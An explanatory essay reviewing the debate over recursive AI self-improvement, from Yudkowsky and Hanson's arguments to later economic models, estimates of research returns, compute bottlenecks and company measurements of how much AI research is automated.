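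Suppose the researchers are themselves programs running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third 4.5. The total converges to 36 months, when their speed becomes infinite. This calculation assumes that the researchers speed up only when a doubling is complete. If their speed rises continuously, the equation is dτ/dt = 2^(τ/18), where t is calendar time in months and τ is the time the researchers experience. Their speed then becomes infinite after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

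Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up, though not by these numbers, since real chips would run into physical limits. The doubling time would stay at eighteen months only if chips became harder to improve just as AI took over the research, and by exactly enough to cancel its extra speed. As an extreme case, he imagined minds running a million times faster than ours. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Turing's death, and he thought it would be odd if their next generation of chips still took a year and a half.

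One objection is that chips were getting harder to improve all along. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping Moore's law on schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the period's twenty or so doublings, that is roughly 14 per cent more effort per doubling. Researchers whose speed doubled each time would still more than offset this increase. If a faster researcher is as good as several slower ones, the doublings take 18 months, then 10.3, then 5.9 and so on, which add up to about 42 months instead of 36.

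Rising difficulty of that size would therefore delay the runaway without preventing it if chip research required only thinking, but researchers also have to build factories and run experiments. Yudkowsky accepted that slow instruments could hold back fast thinkers. Astronomers who thought twice as fast, for example, might still be limited by telescope time. But he argued that most laboratories close at night, which they wouldn't do if equipment were the scarce resource. He also argued that investment would move to faster instruments once thinking was no longer the limit, although those instruments would still take time to build.

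For these reasons, and because an AI could rewrite its code without waiting for new chips, Yudkowsky didn't expect Moore's law to matter much in an actual intelligence explosion. He also expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, remarking that the dominant species on the planet is not the one with the fastest neurons. He kept the folded-in version of Moore's law as an illustration because people find faster minds easier to imagine than smarter ones.

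### Extrapolating a trend or explaining it

Hanson objected to this way of reasoning. He favoured what psychologists call the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately from last year's date than from this year's plan, and planning in more detail makes their forecasts worse. Hanson used as his cases the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry, plus an earlier one with animal brains. He inferred from their spacing and size that another jump was somewhat overdue, and that the economy might then double every week to month.

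Yudkowsky answered with the Lucas critique. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that it held only while the central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped, employers and workers came to expect higher prices, and the trade-off shifted. To predict what happens under a new policy, an economist needs to know what causes the trend, which economists call its microfoundations. Human brains of roughly fixed design produced all the technological progress in recorded history, so in Yudkowsky's view the growth curves for that progress need not hold once the brains change.

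He also complained that each user of the outside view picked a different set of "similar cases". Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose economic transitions, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. He saw no way to settle a disagreement about which cases count as similar, whereas people who disagree about causes can look for evidence.

The critique gives a sound reason to expect the old curves to break, but no measurement of the new ones. Lucas wanted economists to replace surface trends with causes they could estimate. Yudkowsky had very few such estimates, and he admitted that complicated models are hard to fit to sparse data. Hanson's method at least produced a number that could turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky thought that number was suspiciously precise, but it is hardly conservative.

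Their disagreement was sharpest over Hanson's model of an economy filled with copies of human minds. Yudkowsky thought an AI would gain most from spending extra computing power on better-designed minds, less from larger or faster minds, and least from more minds. One fast processor can do the work of several slow ones in turn, but several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. Ten researchers with brains a fifth of the normal size would probably achieve less than one ordinary researcher, and no number of chimpanzees could do a physicist's work. Hanson replied that a model can leave a factor out without treating it as negligible. Yudkowsky objected that all the omitted factors pushed in the same direction, so the forecast would be too low. A good deal of computer science supports ranking larger or faster minds above more minds. Yudkowsky's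 case for ranking better design first relied mainly on the comparison with chimpanzees, where design, size and culture all changed together.

### What more people add

If extra minds add little, large groups of people should perform only slightly better than small ones. In 1999 Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against a World Team. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master advised. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. By Yudkowsky's count, Kasparov's brain had 10^14 synapses and the World Team had something like 10^18.

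In a note added later, Yudkowsky said that Kasparov had been reading the World Team's forum during the game and that this substantially weakened the evidence. Most of the 5,000 voters were also too weak to contribute much, so counting their synapses exaggerates the team's resources. Pooling did help, since the team played far better than its strongest individual members. Yudkowsky blamed the team's shortfall on the limits of speech, which would not constrain AI systems able to copy skills directly.

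Yudkowsky thought science showed the same thing on a larger scale. The number of scientists had grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. What this implies for AI depends on the cause. If discoveries get harder, or have to come one after another, many AIs doing research will meet the same obstacle, as he acknowledged. If the cause is funding committees, stubborn senior scientists and a shortage of room for ambitious newcomers, AI might escape it. He favoured the second kind of explanation but admitted that the sociology of science wasn't his field. The chip figures suggest that the first kind accounts for at least part of the slowdown, because a firm such as Intel has a strong incentive not to waste researchers.

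### Algorithms against hardware

Yudkowsky wrote that in most improving areas of computing, new algorithms on a ten-year-old machine would beat ten-year-old algorithms on a new one. But Grace's study, done while she was a visiting fellow at MIRI, found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware across six areas, including games, physics simulation and the factoring of large numbers. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of that, although the estimates were noisy. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades, and about half of that also came from hardware. Most improvement was incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. Grace warned that some of her cases were well known because they had improved quickly, so even these figures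 may overstate the gains from algorithms.

Progress in Go soon departed from that smooth trend. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the earlier version had used 48. Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, because centuries of human Go knowledge had proved unnecessary and one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design. Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools that outdid people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that he doubted this was close to the last tool a general intelligence would need.

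AlphaGo Zero is also a small working example of reinvestment. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations improved on them, and the network then trained on the improved moves. Its strength rose quickly and then levelled off, while its method of learning stayed the same. The three days of training took a lot of computation, with 4.9 million games and 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. The language models that followed partly support both men's views. Their basic design is simple and general, as Yudkowsky expected, but they learn from a vast amount of accumulated human knowledge.

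All these comparisons assume that progress divides neatly into a hardware part and a software part. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes testing that with two matches. On an old computer, a new engine might need only 1 per cent of the computing power to beat the old engine, a hundredfold gain. On a new computer, the old engine might need 10,000 times as much power as the new one to keep up. If the results differed that much, most of the apparent software progress would consist of ideas that help only on large machines.

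Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with individual innovations removed to measure how much each one reduced the computing power needed. Most reduced it by less than a factor of two. Including published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

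The rest came mainly from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage in parallel. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
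| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. In small training runs, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold while Moore's law would have given a 32-fold improvement. That ratio is well within the range Grace had found for older software.

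The large figures are less certain than the small ones because the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable values), and the 352-fold gain is extrapolated to vastly larger training runs. A factor of 6.5 between the new total and the old one remains unexplained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for gains that grow with scale and found little sign of them, but such gains are hard to detect in its historical data because later models usually had both newer algorithms and more computing power. The experiments separate the two, so they are better evidence on this point, but they cover innovations only up to 2023 and leave out the training methods behind more recent reasoning models.

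Yudkowsky didn't expect the growth of computing power to matter as much as it did, and this is the part of his case that computing trends damage most. He was right that design matters, since without the transformer the models of 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more computing power. He had also noticed that hardware raises the value of better software, just as an innovation that saves 1 per cent is worth far more to a large company than to a small one. But the computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and without that growth the same ideas would have yielded much less. Researchers might not have recognised the best of them, because an idea that works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test.

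An AI confined to its present hardware therefore can't count on repeating the software gains of 2012 to 2023. It might still do well if that hardware were already enormous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when gains depend on scale, software may improve more at a large fixed compute budget than at a small one. But if the next advance comparable to the transformer needs a bigger computer than anyone has yet built, its benefits will arrive only as fast as chip factories and power stations allow.

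## How later researchers modelled and measured the returns

In 2014, a year after Yudkowsky asked for growth models that evidence could rule out, Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence* that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" spent on improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a system improves itself with optimization power proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) points out that recalcitrance might also rise with intelligence. If it rises proportionally, the two cancel out and intelligence grows only linearly. The ratio captures what people who expect a fizzle and people who expect an explosion disagree about, but it is qualitative. Economists had for years been measuring something like recalcitrance, as the rate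 at which new ideas get harder to find.

Only some of the later work takes its question from the 2013 report. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making powerful AI safe, quotes the report's definition of returns on cognitive reinvestment before turning to the economists' equation. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites the report when defining an intelligence explosion. Most of the mathematics comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 for the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but not the 2013 report. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) cites only the 2001 text. *What if automating AI R&D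 triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) do not cite Yudkowsky.

### Jones's equation with AI as the workforce

Applied to AI, Jones's model is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work done per unit of computing power. L is research labour, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. λ measures how strongly the pace of research responds to more labour. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. Like Bostrom's ratio, this rate is effort divided by resistance, but the resistance rises as software improves. With a fixed number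 of researchers, the growth rate falls whenever β is above zero.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA, where C is computing power. The growth rate becomes δC^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ > β. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

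| λ | β | Successive doubling times in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | The total converges to about 41 months |
| Equal to β | Equal to λ | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | Growth keeps slowing |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months, so the equation predicts infinite efficiency on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation can at best describe part of the growth in efficiency, before some limit stops it.

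Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large L might be. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI needed that many for a day's work, OpenAI could run about 20 million such AIs. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies now employ.

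These papers define r differently, so their values can't be compared directly. Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β, while Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation. Growth accelerates when r is above 1 under either definition, but the first row of the table has an r of 2 under Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.5 under Ord's. Estimates of r are also higher if they count equipment and data as research inputs along with labour. An AI confined to fixed hardware can add only labour, so the lower estimate applies to it.

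### Estimates of the returns

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated λ/β from the history of three subfields of AI research, measuring labour by the number of people who had published in each. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. The 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a fizzle.

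Averaging the three subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a recent estimate that the efficiency of AI training doubles every 4.5 months. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months if nothing else slowed it. But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 1 and β falls enough to keep the ratio of λ to β the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate.

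A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some of the progress credited to research labour may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower for an AI on fixed hardware. Estimates of r could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and because a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

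Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the historical record in 2025. According to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's evidence suggests that software progress does not accelerate when the research workforce stays constant, so any acceleration has to come from AI's own contribution to research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how large that contribution would have to be. They assume that 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficient software, because research inputs and software efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must make research at least 1 per cent more productive. A full point,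 which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual value of a point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. To reach 15 per cent, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the value of a point is rising.

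Of the published estimates, this one comes closest to measuring Yudkowsky's k for AI, because it follows an improvement through the whole feedback loop. Its weakest part is its estimate of how much improvements in AI speed up research, which relies on engineers' impressions of their own speed. Another limitation is that the figure of 0.065 comes from the effect of adding computing power. If many software gains appear only on larger computers, better software on fixed hardware would raise the score by less, and each point would have to be worth more than 15 per cent.

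### Experiments as a bottleneck

The formula L = CA counts the computing power that AI researchers need to think, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu investigated to what extent extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase computing power per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can compensate for scarce computing power, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully. Growth then accelerates if λ is larger than β, as before.

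If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power eventually limits what a growing number of AI researchers can achieve. Growth can then keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. If labour and computing power have equal shares, growth in the first row of the table changes from explosive to steady exponential.

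They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using total research computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58. When they instead counted how many experiments each firm could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large-scale experiments. The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

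Neither estimate is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing costs differently, the higher one fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. The lower one assumes that every firm, in every year, divided its computing power between research and training in the same ratio as OpenAI in 2024, a figure they took from a single press report. This assumption makes the number of large-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

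If the lower estimate is right, AI still helps to improve AI, but only as fast as new chips arrive. Computing power then limits the pace of improvement, as delayed neutrons limited the pace of the reaction in Fermi's pile. Researchers could ease this limit by learning more from small experiments, but a single improvement of that kind would give only a temporary boost. To sustain it, they would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones.

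### The time each round takes

Jones's equation also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers must train a better AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He shows that if this time is fixed, AI cannot reach infinite ability by any finite date, because only a finite number of cycles can occur before then and each adds a finite amount.

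Suppose that in each round a system's ability grows by its own square. In the corresponding continuous equation, ability reaches infinity at a finite time. With rounds of fixed length, a system that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, which is extremely fast growth but always finite. Ability can reach infinity only if the rounds shrink quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on all fit within two years, so even a constant gain per round is enough. If the rounds instead last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, and ability stays finite at every date, however large the gains.

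In the first row of the table, the fifth doubling takes three months and later ones take less. Some training runs already last three months or more. Efficiency could improve that fast only if training became faster, each round more than doubled efficiency, or developers improved existing models without retraining them.

Ord thinks generation times will probably stop falling at some minimum. In that case, growth would speed up while AI replaced human researchers, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and level off as the remaining improvements ran out. This could still be dangerous, because even a one-time tenfold speedup in AI research would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

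Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a threshold like Yudkowsky's k with a delay. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress but doesn't change the number. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, regardless of how much a company spends. The number can pass 1 well before anyone notices progress speeding up.

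Burtsev's model also allows an explosion that no single company could produce. Suppose each of two companies gets back 0.6 of any improvement through its own research, while the other gains 0.5 by learning from it. Neither would reach the threshold of 1 alone, but together they reach 1.1. The result would be a global takeoff driven by sharing. Davidson and three co-authors applied similar mathematics in 2026 to software, hardware and the wider economy. According to Chan and colleagues, the study found that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. There are no good data yet on which tasks those would be.

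Jones's equation is also limited when A stands for efficiency, because it then describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and says an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint about Hanson's economy of copied minds. Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

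Modelling intelligence directly would require a scale for it, and the choice of scale affects the result. Chess programs, for instance, have improved linearly when measured by Elo rating but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Measurements from AI companies

To estimate reinvested returns, researchers need to know how much faster research goes when AI improves. Companies have more often published the share of the work that AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Chan and colleagues give the share in March as 1 per cent. These figures measure automation, and progress could still slow down even if AI did all the research, as in the last row of the table.

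Tests of AI on research tasks have given mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete, given hours or days. An automated system has also devised research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues report that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. These results measure the quality of AI's research, but not how much a better model speeds up work on its successor. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers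 become when they use more capable AI.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Sixteen nevertheless expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Limits on computing power came up in eleven interviews and limits on data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors.

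The interviews are a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviewers also defined an intelligence explosion as leading to "exponential growth", which in Jones's equation is the borderline case where λ equals β. A participant could therefore expect an explosion in that sense without expecting growth rates to rise. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with having the ideas. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, not producing them.
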